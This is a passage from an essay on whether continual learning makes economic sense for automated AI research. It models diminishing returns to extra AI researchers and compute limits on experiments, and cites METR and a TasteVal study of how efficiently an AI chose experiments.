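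One reason for the gap is that research involves several kinds of work, and the slowest kind sets the pace. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times as productive, because its weaker skills and judgement slow the work. According to Anthropic, Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still falls far short of them at choosing goals.

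This affects the break-even point for continual learning, which assumed that research speed is proportional to the number of researchers. Suppose instead that multiplying research labour by x multiplies speed by x^λ, where λ is below 1 if extra labour is less useful. Running 1/m as many researchers then multiplies the time by m^λ instead of m, and the condition becomes

m^λ < 3.2, or m < 3.2^(1/λ).

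If a fourfold increase in labour had doubled Anthropic's progress, λ would be 0.5, and continual learning could make each researcher 10 times as expensive before retraining became faster. With a twelvefold increase, λ would be 0.28 and the limit would be about 65. These results are only illustrative because the productivity figures are doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to be as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything. If the true gain is only about twofold, λ is close to 1 and the limit returns to 3.2.

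The extra cost of continual learning therefore matters least when adding more AI researchers would help little. A laboratory that already has more of them than it can use loses little by running fewer but better ones.

### Are experiments the tighter limit?

Extra researchers may add so little because experiments limit how many ideas they can test. Testing an idea for training AI usually requires training a model, which uses chips, and the number of chips is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. A laboratory could run a million researchers with a million ideas and still have enough chips to test only a few thousand of those ideas properly. Some results also appear only in large experiments, so researchers can't always use small ones instead.

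The effect on continual learning is easy to calculate if researchers and experiments always have to grow together. Let a be the share of compute that goes on running the researchers, and let experiments take the rest. Learning multiplies the first part by m, so the same amount of research costs

am + (1 − a)

times as much as before. When researchers take the whole budget, the limit on m is 3.2. It rises to 5.4 when they take half, and to 23 when they take a tenth. At a tenth, learning once from every token (m = 4) would increase the cost of research by only 30%.

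The need for experiments may not slow progress as much as some claim. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips test about twice as many ideas on models of a given ability, though this helps less if the models that researchers need to test keep getting larger. Researchers can also think harder before they use the chips. OpenAI accepts that deep learning depends on experiments more than mathematics does, but points out that people have often missed simple ideas for years. An AI that finds such ideas by reasoning could make a great deal of progress with few tests.

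The evidence is mixed but has shifted against a hard limit. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the published version.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. The study gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. If this result carries over to frontier research, a laboratory limited by experiments would benefit about as much as if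 it had 2.3 times as many chips to run them. It may not carry over fully, because the tasks are much smaller than the decisions behind a new frontier model.

An AI researcher that keeps learning could be more efficient still, because it would remember which of its earlier experiments had failed and why. If researchers use a tenth of the compute and m = 4, learning adds 0.3 to a compute budget of 1. Experiments use the other 0.9, so the laboratory recovers the added compute if learning lets it skip a third of them. But efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025 through releases of new fixed-weight models. A laboratory that expects the next model to need half as many experiments has less reason to spend compute on learning in the current one, unless the next model can use what the current one learns.
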